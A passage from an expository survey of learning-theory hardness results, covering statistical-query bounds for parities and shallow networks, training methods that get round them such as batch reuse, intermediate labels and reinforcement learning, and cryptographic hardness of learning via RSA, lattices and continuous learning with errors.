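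SQ dimension also limits how small a network can be. Singh and colleagues prove that, for the gradient learners they consider, a network with n inputs must start with at least on the order of dτ²/n² neurons that respond in different ways, up to approximation factors.

### Shallow networks with well-behaved inputs

Parity is an abrupt function of discrete inputs, so smooth functions of continuous inputs might be easier to learn, at least when a small network generated the labels.

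Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, constructed smooth targets that are still hard. Each one adds up a hidden subset S of the n inputs and passes the total through a wave:

f_S(x) = φ(∑ xᵢ over all i in S).

The wave φ is a row of evenly spaced bumps, each made from two sigmoid units, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1. For sigmoids of steepness s, the bumps are 4/s apart. A network with one hidden layer can compute the whole function with about s√n units, up to a logarithmic factor. The inputs can come from any logconcave distribution, such as the Gaussian or the uniform distribution on an interval.

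Two of these targets, f_S and f_T, are nearly uncorrelated when the subsets S and T differ in many places. The total of the inputs they share doesn't determine the rest of the total for S. If that remainder typically varies by more than the distance between bumps, the full total could fall almost anywhere on the wave, so the shared inputs give little information about f_S. There are exponentially many subsets of size n/2 that differ enough from one another for this to hold.

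Song and colleagues conclude that an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to do even slightly better than a constant guess. They assume that each answer is about as accurate as an average over s²n examples and that the query functions don't change too abruptly, a condition the usual gradients meet.

They also trained networks on these targets, with 50, 100 or 200 inputs and 50,000 training examples. They tried one, two and four hidden layers, sigmoid and ReLU units, three learning rates, batches of 64 to 256 and three input distributions, and kept the best result for each target. Once s√n passed about 5, even the best network did no better than predicting a constant. With n = 100 inputs, that threshold corresponds to a steepness s of 0.5 and bumps 8 units apart, while a sum of 50 inputs with unit variance has a standard deviation of about 7. Training therefore failed at roughly the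 point where the sum began to spread over more than one bump, as the proof would suggest.

The theorem's main weakness is its limit on accuracy. Goel and colleagues object that the theorem cannot rule out gradient descent with large batches, because wave functions are only nearly uncorrelated. The functions in their own construction are exactly uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. Each function is a network that uses k of the n inputs and has one hidden unit for each of the 2ᵏ ways to put plus and minus signs on them. A unit's output is added if the number of minus signs is even and subtracted if it is odd.

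With k = 2 and ReLU units, four hidden units give

f(x) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

This function is continuous, but flipping the sign of either x₁ or x₂ flips the sign of the output. In general, flipping the sign of any selected input does the same, so the function behaves like a parity of signs.

The zero correlations follow from this symmetry. If S and T are different subsets of size k, some input belongs to S but not to T. Changing that input's sign reverses the sign of f_S and leaves f_T unchanged, so the product f_S f_T changes sign too. Since a Gaussian input is equally likely to be positive or negative, the product averages to zero.

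A network in this family with m hidden units selects log₂ m of the n inputs, so the family's size grows roughly as n^(log m), which is faster than any polynomial in n once m grows with n. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, each network selects 10 inputs and the family has about 2.6 × 10²³ members. Goel and colleagues also had to prove that the functions are far enough from zero that a constant would not fit them. They conclude that gradient descent with squared loss cannot reach a small error in polynomial time, whatever polynomial-size network it trains. Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues independently proved a stronger bound, exponential in the number of hidden units.

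For real-valued labels, the result is limited to queries for a correlation with the label, because uncorrelated targets are not always hard to tell apart. For example, Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian inputs, but SQ algorithms can learn some large classes of them efficiently by querying other kinds of average. When the labels are +1 or −1, with probabilities set by the network's output, Goel and colleagues extend their bound to all SQ algorithms, and so to gradient descent with any efficiently computable loss.

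### Hard classes with easy members

Goel and colleagues explain that a class is hard to learn if any part of it is hard. The SQ argument covers nearly every member of their special family, but that family is a tiny part of the class of all networks with one hidden layer. The rest could be easy, so saying that "gradient descent cannot learn one-hidden-layer networks" would overstate these results.

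Researchers have found efficient algorithms for learning one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs when the hidden units' weight vectors are close to perpendicular, or when all the output weights are positive. The hard family of networks used to prove the lower bound has neither property, since it has 2ᵏ weight vectors in k dimensions and half of its output weights are negative.

The same reasoning applies to decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of log₂ n bits, so Reyzin lists decision trees among the classes that are not efficiently learnable from statistical queries. People still train useful decision trees every day, but Reyzin adds that even trees drawn uniformly at random are hard to learn under unfavourable input distributions.

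Symmetry occasionally extends a bound to one particular function, as it did for parities of half the bits. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) uses this approach for the Möbius function, which is 0 for whole numbers divisible by the square of a prime, and otherwise +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. The bound rules out even a slight improvement on guessing, but only for a form of gradient descent that fits the SQ model.

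### Flat saddles instead of bad minima

An SQ bound shows that training must fail on some targets, but not how it fails. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, by Zach Furman and colleagues, studies this failure in tree tensor networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly.

In such a network, each bit enters at a leaf of a tree as the vector (1, 0) or (0, 1). Each node combines its input vectors using a table of trainable numbers, and its output is linear in each input separately. A 2 × 2 × 2 table can represent any logical operation on two bits, including XOR, so a tree of these tables can compute any parity. Kearns's theorem therefore applies, and gradient descent on the average loss cannot learn the whole class of parities in polynomially many steps.

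Furman and colleagues prove that if one of these networks can represent the target, every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss. Minimum norm means that no weights with a smaller norm compute the same function. If training starts from such weights and takes very small steps, the weights keep this property. The researchers also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also construct a bad local minimum that exists without the minimum-norm condition. Even without the condition, every imperfect solution has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

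At the "halfway" point, every number in every table is ½, and the network outputs ½ whatever the input. For the parity of all n bits, this is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions lead downhill. Leaving it is hard because the root and all n/2 nodes at the edge of the tree have to change together. If one of them keeps its table of ½s, the terms that would move the output towards the parity cancel exactly.

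As a result, a small move of length r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For n = 64 bits, the exponent is 33, so halving the length of the move divides the largest possible gain by about 8.6 billion. At an ordinary saddle, a small downhill displacement grows exponentially, so training soon escapes. At a saddle this flat, the escape time from an initial displacement r grows as a high power of 1/r.

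In this model, a way to reduce the loss exists but is hard to find. This is consistent with the SQ bounds, but the connection is unproven. The saddle arises for the parity of all n bits, whereas Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset, and Furman and colleagues do not show that training runs must pass near the saddle. They also note that random noise in SGD might help it escape, and leave a rigorous analysis for later work. They conjecture that similar saddles may explain why other targets are hard to learn.

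Furman and colleagues regard worst-case results as an unrealistic guide to practical deep learning, given how well it works. Yet the results constrain explanations of that success. The absence of bad local minima cannot be the whole explanation, because parity also has no bad local minima and is still hard to learn. Practical targets must have some further property that parity lacks. They do not identify this property, but they cite a proposal by Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz about targets computed by a tree of logical operations. If the intermediate results correlate with the final label, gradient descent can find them one at a time. For parity, an intermediate result has zero correlation with the label until it includes every bit.

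## Training changes that get round the parity bounds

The bounds on learning parity assume that the learner receives only averages over many examples, that each label gives only the final answer, and that the inputs are uniformly random. Dropping one of these assumptions can make large parities learnable, with drawbacks that differ from case to case.

### Single examples instead of averages

Networks built to imitate other learning algorithms rely on gradients that preserve the details of single examples. *On the universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows how to build such a network for any learning problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. The network has polynomial size and reaches almost the same accuracy as that algorithm when SGD trains it on one example at a time. Its starting weights do not depend on the target function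 or the data.

Abbe and Sandon build a network that works like a computer whose memory is updated by SGD. An algorithm that learns from a stream of examples repeatedly combines a new example with its memory and updates the memory. They build a circuit for this computation out of network units and store the memory in a separate set of weights. On each example, the circuit reads the memory weights and computes which ones should change. The SGD step then changes those weights and leaves the circuit unchanged.

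This is possible because the gradient for a weight is the signal entering the weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to the signal leaving it. A circuit that controls either factor controls whether the weight changes. After training, the network reads its memory once more to label a new input.

For parity, the memory has to hold up to n partly solved equations with n coefficients each, or about 10,000 bits when n = 100. Some such memory requirement is unavoidable. A theorem by Ran Raz, cited by Abbe and Sandon, implies that a network with far fewer than n²/log n weights of ordinary precision cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples, although a much smaller network can represent them.

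The construction tolerates small errors in every weight at every step, but not averaging the gradient over examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, the longer version of the paper, proves that full gradient descent fails on parity for large n, even with 2^(n/10) steps and noise of variance only 2^(−n/10). SGD also fails if it is limited to changing fewer than about n/log n weights per step.

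Ordinary networks start from random weights and contain no such circuit. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that a network with random Gaussian initial weights will fail to learn any target with which it is almost uncorrelated at the start, whether it is trained with SGD or full gradient descent. They also concede that their construction may have no practical use. Anyone who knows the learning algorithm well enough to build it into a network could run the algorithm directly.

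### A second step on the same batch

With squared loss, a gradient on fresh examples depends on the target only through a correlation with the label. But engineers usually train on the same data several times. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even one repetition can greatly increase what a network learns.

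They study Gaussian inputs and real-valued labels. Suppose the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along a hidden direction that the network has to find. The obvious signal would be a correlation between y and z, but

E[yz] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0.

Cubing the label first would solve the problem, because E[y³z] = 324.

Reusing an example has a similar effect. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a single neuron σ(w·x) whose weights start at zero. They leave out the part of the gradient that does not involve the label. With learning rate η, the first step on an example (x, y) gives

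w = ησ′(0) y x.

The neuron's input on the same example is now w·x = cy, where c = ησ′(0)‖x‖². The second step therefore moves the weights in proportion to

y σ′(cy) x.

Expanding σ′ as a power series gives terms in y, y², y³ and so on, and the cubic term points towards the hidden direction. On a fresh example x′, the neuron's input would instead depend on x·x′, which is comparatively small in high dimensions and unrelated to the new label.

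Dandi and colleagues prove a version of this for whole batches. After the first step, the weights may show no sign of the hidden direction, but each neuron's response to a training example already depends on that example's label. In simulations with 5,000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples, gradient descent on a reused batch began to find the direction of this cubic target in two steps, but it found nothing with fresh batches. According to earlier theory, SGD on single fresh examples needs on the order of n² steps for n input dimensions, or about 25 million here.

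Lee and colleagues prove that a variant of SGD with reused batches learns any fixed polynomial of one hidden direction, and not only the direction itself, from about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for learners limited to correlations had suggested that this would take n^(p/2) examples, where p is the lowest degree in the target's Hermite expansion and can be large. The proofs still use a simplified form of ordinary training. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) notes that the layers are trained separately or at different speeds.

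General statistical query (SQ) bounds still hold, because an SQ learner could always query the average of y³z. Dandi and colleagues expect those bounds to apply to gradient descent with about n examples. Some targets also remain hard because of symmetry. If the label is the same for z and −z, no function of the label correlates with z. In simulations by Dandi and colleagues, neither method made progress on such a target.

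They also list a hard direction in the target z₁z₂z₃, a Gaussian counterpart of a three-bit parity. Flipping the signs of z₁ and z₂ leaves this product unchanged, so no function of the label can correlate with z₁. For a parity of actual bits, the label is always +1 or −1, so y² = 1 and y³ = y, and transforming the label adds nothing.

Even so, for the same amount of training, the transformers in Paren's experiments did better at 18 bits with fewer examples repeated more often. The cubing mechanism cannot explain this. One possible reason is that the lower bound in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gets weaker as the dataset shrinks. Different parities are exactly uncorrelated over all inputs, but over N random examples their correlations are typically about 1/√N. Nobody has shown that this explains Paren's result.

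### Labels for the intermediate steps

Suppose the target is the parity of 8 hidden bits out of 16. There are 12,870 possible subsets. Now suppose that each training example also gives the running parity after every hidden bit from the second onwards. If the hidden bits are

−1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1,

the seven running parities are

−1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1.

Each running parity is the product of two values already available, the previous running parity and one more input bit, except the first, which is the product of two input bits. The learner chooses from 120 pairs at the first step and 231 at the last, when it has six earlier results as well as the 16 inputs. By the Parseval calculation, the typical signal at the last step can be as large as 1/√231, or about 0.07, compared with 0.009 for the whole parity.

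The difference grows quickly. With 32 hidden bits out of 64, intermediate labels leave at most 4,371 candidate pairs at each step, so the signal can be about 0.015. Without those labels, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate subsets, and the typical signal is below one in a billion.

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua used this idea in their 2023 work on sub-task decomposition. Kim and Suzuki report that the three proved a simple recurrent network of polynomial size can learn parity in polynomially many steps if the loss includes the intermediate results. They used teacher forcing, where the network is given the correct earlier results during training, rather than its own predictions, when it predicts the next one.

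Kim and Suzuki extended the positive result to a one-layer transformer that writes a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before a final answer. They arrange the multiplications as a tree. For eight bits, the model multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the four results in pairs, then multiplies the remaining two. This still takes seven multiplications, but errors pass through only three levels.

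A fixed function in the transformer's feedforward layer turns the average of two bits into their product, so the transformer does not have to learn multiplication. The function outputs −1 when the average is 0, which means the bits differ, and +1 when the average is 1 or −1, which means they agree. Training only has to find which two positions to average at each step.

Multiplying an intermediate label by the right pair of earlier values gives +1 on every example. With a wrong pair, the product is generally −1 as often as +1, and its average over 10,000 examples is about 0.01 in size. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with teacher forcing and somewhat more than n² examples, a single gradient step finds the right positions for every product in the tree.

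Without teacher forcing, early mistakes corrupt all later results. In the proof, training then takes log₂ k steps for k hidden bits, one per level of the tree, and a filter blocks later levels until earlier ones produce useful output. The loss still compares every intermediate result with its correct value.

The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits. With 32 hidden bits, a model trained only on final answers stayed at chance. Models trained with teacher forcing or the filter solved the task. A model trained with intermediate labels but without either aid improved on some steps but never predicted the final answer better than chance.

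The theoretical gap between learning with and without intermediate steps is smaller at realistic sample sizes. With gradients as accurate as those in the positive result, Kim and Suzuki's lower bound applies only when there are more than n¹¹ examples. With n¹⁵ examples, it rules out success only in fewer than about n training steps. The number of training steps it rules out becomes exponential when the number of examples is exponential.

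A model does not have to keep writing out the intermediate steps after training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn, in stages, to compute a parity of k hidden bits internally, so 32 hidden bits require five layers. The transformer still needs the intermediate labels during training.

Those labels nearly reveal the hidden subset, because multiplying two consecutive running parities cancels everything except the newest hidden bit. With 16 possible positions, about ten examples are usually enough to tell which bit it is. However, someone who already knows the subset has to write the labels.

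This information also helps algorithms other than gradient descent. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) considers parities with random errors, which no known polynomial-time method can learn from final labels alone. A simple polynomial-time algorithm recovers the subset from written steps, even if different writers take the hidden bits in different orders.

### Whether reinforcement learning can find the steps

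In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If rewarding correct final answers were enough for the model to discover the intermediate steps, nobody would need to supply them.

For a hidden parity, this reward gives almost no guidance. A model that picks seven of the eight hidden bits correctly and one wrongly computes the parity of a different subset, so its answer is right half the time, no better than guessing. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) both identify this problem. If the model answers ŷ, its average reward is (1 + E[ŷy])/2, which depends only on the correlation between ŷ and the label y. The SQ argument therefore applies again when training averages over enough attempts.

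*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* also analyses an easier problem, in which each additional mistake makes a correct final answer less likely. Reinforcement learning solves it in a number of iterations that grows only with the square of the number of reasoning steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) has a positive result for following a chain of links to its end.

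Transformers can learn parity when some of the training data contain worked solutions and reinforcement learning follows ordinary training. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the parity of all 50 input bits. A quarter of the training sequences included the running parities, and the rest gave only the answer. After ordinary training on more than 12 million sequences, the model performed at chance when it always chose the most probable next symbol. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% with comparatively few additional sequences.

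The model had already learned the long method but seldom used it. It produced long answers about 25% of the time, matching the data, and these were correct. Its short answers were guesses. Rewarding correct answers keeps all the long ones and half the short ones, so if p is the share of long answers, one round of training changes it to

2p/(1 + p).

One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%. Once the share passes one third, the model uses the long method by default, because long answers then outnumber the short ones that begin with the same symbol. Reaching that point from 1% takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is efficient for a simplified linear model and a reward that also checks the written steps, unless worked solutions are exponentially rare.

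Here, reinforcement learning amplified a method the model had already learned from the data. It could not do so when the model had not learned the method in earlier training, as with seven-digit multiplication when only 10% of the examples showed the working.

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* first shows the model most of a worked solution, so that it only has to finish it, and then reveals less and less as training continues. This worked on a chain of three-bit parities with a limited number of examples, though each example still needs a full solution.

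Language models start with far more useful material, because their training text contains many worked arguments. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that, in mathematical reasoning, reinforcement learning mostly reranks words the model already favours, and does so at relatively few points. In *POPE* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on hard problems eventually earned some reward on only about 6% of them. But on school mathematics problems, Tsilivis and colleagues saw a Llama model exceed the accuracy it had reached from worked solutions alone, with answers that no longer resembled those solutions. They suspect it was drawing on its original training text.

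### Inputs that reveal the subset

Changing the input distribution can also expose the hidden bits. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) considers parities of k hidden bits, where k is odd. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the hidden bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are random.

Because k is odd, the label in the second half equals the common value of the hidden bits. Over the whole dataset, each hidden bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label, while the others have none. The first gradient step picks out the hidden bits, and later steps learn how to combine them. (With an even k, the label in the second half would always be +1 and this signal would vanish.)

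Daniely and Malach prove that a network with one hidden layer learns these parities by gradient descent. They also prove that a linear classifier on fixed features cannot, unless the number of features or the size of its weights is exponential in k. So the task still requires a network to learn features. But the guarantee covers only subsets with k at most about the tenth root of n. Constant factors aside, k = 3 would need 59,049 input bits. The trainer also has to know the subset to generate the data.

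Biased inputs avoid that last requirement. Suppose every bit, hidden or not, has an average of μ instead of 0. The average of y times a hidden bit is μ^(k−1), because that bit cancels from the product. For a bit that isn't hidden, it is μ^(k+1). With k = 10 and bits that are +1 in 95% of cases, μ is 0.9 and the two averages are 0.39 and 0.31. A few thousand examples are enough to tell them apart. If μ is chosen to maximize the difference between the averages, that difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/k as k grows.

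This suggests a curriculum, which presents easier examples first. The network trains on biased inputs until it has found the hidden bits, then switches to uniform ones. The trainer needs labels for inputs they choose, which a fixed dataset may not provide. After finding the bits, the network must still compute their parity on uniform inputs. When there are many hidden bits, that can be hard even with no irrelevant ones, as the results on Gaussian starting weights showed.

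### Refuted forecasts and changed problems

None of these methods refutes an SQ theorem. Abbe and Sandon's construction falls outside the theorems because it uses single examples. It refutes the broader claim that SGD cannot learn parity on any network, but it does not contradict the forecast for ordinary networks.

Researchers had often treated the lower bounds for correlations as limits on SGD, and a 2023 conjecture was that SGD could not beat them by reusing batches of data. Dandi and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both disproved the conjecture for real-valued labels, but the general SQ bounds and the forecast for parity still hold.

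Intermediate labels and altered inputs change the problem by giving the learner a usable signal about the subset, which uniform inputs and final labels alone do not provide. Reinforcement learning on worked solutions does the same. If reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer and the learner has no prior hint of the subset, the problem is as hard as before.

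## Functions hidden by cryptography

Gaussian elimination can learn parities that gradient descent cannot, so a statistical-query (SQ) bound does not rule out that another algorithm could learn the same targets. Cryptography provides targets that no efficient algorithm can learn, assuming that certain codes are hard to break.

That proviso is difficult to avoid. Proofs that assume nothing beyond P ≠ NP usually apply only to proper learning. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, discuss targets of the form "A or B", where A and B each require certain bits to be 1. Finding a good answer in that form is NP-hard. But "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" is the same function as

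(x₁ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₂ or x₄).

A learner that may answer this way can start with every two-bit condition and delete each one that a positive example breaks. According to *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021), all lower bounds for improper learning known at the time rested on cryptography or on the difficulty of randomly drawn problems.

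### The pseudorandom-function argument

A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each possible secret key. Anyone with the key can compute its function quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the function from one that labels each input by a coin toss, even if the test can query the function on any input.

Suppose an efficient learner could reach 60% accuracy on such a function after seeing 10,000 examples. Someone could then build this test for an unknown function:

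1. Get the function's labels for 10,000 random inputs and give them to the learner.
2. Try the learner's predictor on 1,000 new inputs.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if it gets more than 550 right, and "random" otherwise.

On a pseudorandom function, the predictor gets about 600 right. If the labels are coin tosses, the old ones carry no information about the new ones, so any predictor gets about 500 right, with a standard deviation of 16. The test is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from coin tosses this reliably, so the learner cannot exist. For a learner with a smaller advantage ε over guessing, the test would need about 1/ε² new inputs in the second step, which is still a polynomial number unless ε is negligible.

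The argument assumes only that the learner and its predictor run in polynomial time, so it covers SGD on single examples, Gaussian elimination and algorithms not yet invented. It also covers improper learning, because the predictor can take any form.

The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of data. With a 128-bit key, the family has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions, and each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 150 examples, the right key would almost certainly be the only one left, but finding it by elimination would mean trying every key. The family is also tiny compared with the set of all functions on 128-bit inputs, so its size does not explain the difficulty.

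One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Work by Oded Goldreich and colleagues in 1986 implies that if such functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all circuits of some polynomial size. This class is very broad, so later researchers looked for simpler classes that are still hard to learn.

### Decryption as a learning problem

Kearns and Valiant found simpler targets in public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of decryption. If Eve could learn decryption from these examples, she could read everyone's messages to Alice. Yet decryption is a simple function, because Alice can compute it quickly with her key.

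In the RSA system, Alice multiplies two secret primes to get a number N, which she publishes with an exponent e. If N = 33 and e = 3, the message 5 is encrypted as 26, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 33. Because Alice knows that 33 = 3 × 11, she can work out the decryption exponent, 7. She then recovers the message by dividing 26⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. In the corresponding learning problem, the input is 26 and the label is the last binary digit of 5, which is 1. An earlier theorem shows that predicting this digit even slightly better than chance is enough to recover whole messages, so a learner can beat chance only if RSA is breakable.

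Kearns and Valiant then made decryption easier for Alice by adding the repeated squares of the ciphertext to each input. In this example, they are 26, 16 and 25, the remainders of 26, 26² and 26⁴. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice only has to multiply these three numbers and take the remainder, which is again 5. The squares don't help Eve, because she could have computed them herself. With these extra inputs, a threshold circuit of constant depth can decrypt. Each unit in such a circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are 1, so the circuit is a simple neural network. Learning these networks is therefore at least as hard as breaking RSA, and Kearns and Valiant proved the same for factoring certain large numbers.

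The inputs in this proof are ciphertexts with their squares attached, which is not a typical dataset. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* extended the result to uniformly random bits, even when the learner can request the label of any input. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* also showed that such requests do not remove the difficulty. Its proof uses an encryption system that stays secure even when attackers can get ciphertexts of their choice decrypted.

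### From circuits to shallow networks

In 2006, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved that intersections of n^ε halfspaces are hard to learn for any constant ε > 0, with n-bit inputs drawn from a non-uniform distribution. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which one threshold unit can detect. A network with a single hidden layer can therefore compute an intersection by checking that all its hidden units fire. One halfspace is easy to learn, but Daniely and Vardi note that nobody knew an efficient algorithm for intersections of even two under arbitrary input distributions.

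These results assume that the shortest vector problem is hard. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of d given vectors in d dimensions, and the problem is to find its shortest nonzero vector, or one that is not much longer. In hundreds of dimensions, the given vectors can all be long and give little indication of which combinations are short. This is a worst-case assumption, so it requires only that the problem be hard for some lattices.

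Daniely and Vardi instead assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a secret string of n bits into a much longer one. A fixed rule computes each output bit from k bits of the secret, whose positions are chosen at random and made public, and k stays constant as n grows. One proposed rule takes the parity of some of the k bits and flips it if most of the others are 1. If the rule is good, no efficient test can distinguish the output from random bits.

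Each output bit becomes a labelled example, with the k positions as the input and the bit as the label. The test from the pseudorandom-function argument then applies, with some of the bits used for training and the rest for checking the predictor. Because each label depends on only k bits of the secret, a very small network can compute it. Daniely and Vardi prove that these classes are hard:

| Network | Inputs |
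|---|---|
| One hidden layer, with a number of ReLU units that grows arbitrarily slowly | Bit strings from an unfavourable distribution |
| One hidden layer of n^ε units and a ReLU output | Independent bits that favour one value |
| Two hidden layers with n^ε units in total and a ReLU output | Uniformly random bits |
| Two hidden layers with n^ε units in total and a ReLU output | Gaussian |

Under a more specific assumption about the parity-and-majority rule, learning a network with a fixed number k of hidden units takes time at least on the order of n^(k/21), or n¹⁰ for 210 units.

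Gaussian inputs require an extra step. A network could turn each coordinate into a bit by taking its sign, but with moderate weights it can only approximate the sign's jump at zero with a steep slope, so coordinates close to zero give intermediate values instead of bits. Daniely and Vardi therefore subtract a penalty from the output whenever a coordinate is close to zero, and the final ReLU turns negative results into zero. Anyone with a labelled bit string can make a labelled Gaussian example by giving each bit a random magnitude and applying the same penalty to the label, so a learner for the Gaussian problem would solve the original one.

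Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, refined this conversion so that it needs only two hidden layers, again with Gaussian inputs and exact labels. Daniely and Vardi's Gaussian result needs three if the output ReLU counts as one. Chen and colleagues assume the hardness of Learning with Rounding, a problem in which each example consists of a random vector and its inner product with a secret vector, taken modulo q and rounded to a coarser scale. Without the rounding, linear algebra would recover the secret. The assumption is slightly stronger than usual, because it has to rule out algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time.

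Some learners can request the network's output on any input, as someone trying to copy a commercial model could. With this access, an efficient algorithm can learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. But if either of two standard cryptographic assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network of some larger constant depth.

### A single cosine neuron

Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, studied a target with just one neuron:

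f(x) = cos(2πγ w·x).

The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, w is a hidden unit vector, and the frequency γ is at least 2√d. With d = 100 and γ = 20, the wave completes 20 cycles as w·x moves by one standard deviation. Each label also contains a small error, which may shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/d. If the errors are below a small constant, w can be identified up to sign from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, but the method tries exponentially many directions.

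The proof that nothing much faster works goes through a problem called Continuous Learning with Errors (CLWE). A solver receives pairs (x, z). Either z is a random number between −½ and ½ that has nothing to do with x, or

z = γ w·x + noise, minus the nearest whole number.

In the second case, z shows how far the wave is through a cycle, but not which cycle it is in. The solver must decide which kind of pairs it has received.

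Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. The two problems have similar geometry because CLWE inputs with z close to 0 lie near parallel planes spaced 1/γ apart, and lattice points also lie on evenly spaced parallel planes. Finding widely spaced planes for a lattice amounts to finding a short vector in a related lattice.

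A learner for the cosine neuron would solve CLWE. Replace every z with cos(2πz). The cosine repeats after each whole number, so the subtraction makes no difference, and

cos(2πz) = cos(2πγ w·x) + an error of at most 2π times the noise.

If the noise is 0.001, the error is at most about 0.006. The pairs are now slightly noisy examples of the neuron, so we can train the learner on some of them and measure its squared error on the rest. If there is a hidden direction, the squared error falls noticeably below ½, the error of always guessing 0. If z has nothing to do with x, no predictor can beat ½, so we can tell from the error which kind of pairs they were. The same proof works for any periodic function with a bounded slope.

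With exact labels, however, the problem becomes easy. Song, Zadik and Bruna give an efficient algorithm that recovers w, up to sign, from only d + 1 examples. The inverse cosine of a label, divided by 2π, is a number cᵢ between 0 and ½ that satisfies

γ w·xᵢ = ±cᵢ + Kᵢ,

where the sign and the whole number Kᵢ are unknown. Once they are known, solving linear equations gives w. To find them, the algorithm uses the fact that any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions have a combination λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … that equals zero, with multipliers λᵢ that are not all zero. Applying the same multipliers to the equations above makes the left-hand sides cancel:

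0 = Σ λᵢ(±cᵢ + Kᵢ).

Take one dimension, with γw = 2.3 and inputs 1 and 1.7. Then γw·x is 2.3 for one input and 3.91 for the other, so c₁ = 0.3 with K₁ = 2, and c₂ = 0.09 with a minus sign and K₂ = 4. The multipliers 1.7 and −1 give

1.7 × (0.3 + 2) − (−0.09 + 4) = 0.

The algorithm can calculate 1.7, 0.3 and 0.09, and must find the signs and whole numbers. It writes the search as a shortest vector problem and applies LLL, a lattice reduction method from 1982. LLL guarantees only a vector within an exponential factor of the shortest, which would be too weak for the lattices in the hardness proof. That guarantee suffices here because, with enough digits, every false solution is far longer than the true one.

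For d = 10, the theorem guarantees success only if the labels are accurate to about 5,300 decimal places. Gaussian elimination also needs noise-free labels to find a parity. The SQ bounds for cosine neurons hold even with exact labels, so they correctly describe learners that rely on averages, but it would be wrong to apply them to all algorithms.

### One hidden layer with Gaussian noise

The label errors in the cosine result may depend on the input, so the difficulty might come from the errors rather than the target. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, answered this objection by adding Gaussian noise to every label. If the added noise has standard deviation σ and the noise in z has a much smaller standard deviation s, replacing the input-dependent error with pure Gaussian noise changes the distribution of an example by at most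 about 0.4s/σ. With 10,000 examples and s/σ equal to one in a million, the total change is at most 0.004. A learner that can handle Gaussian noise would therefore almost always handle these examples too.

They also replaced the cosine with a zigzag wave. A network with one hidden layer of 4R + 2 ReLU units can reproduce this wave exactly for R cycles on either side of zero. With d = 100 and γ = 20, 402 units cover five standard deviations on either side, and fewer than one Gaussian input in a million falls outside that range.

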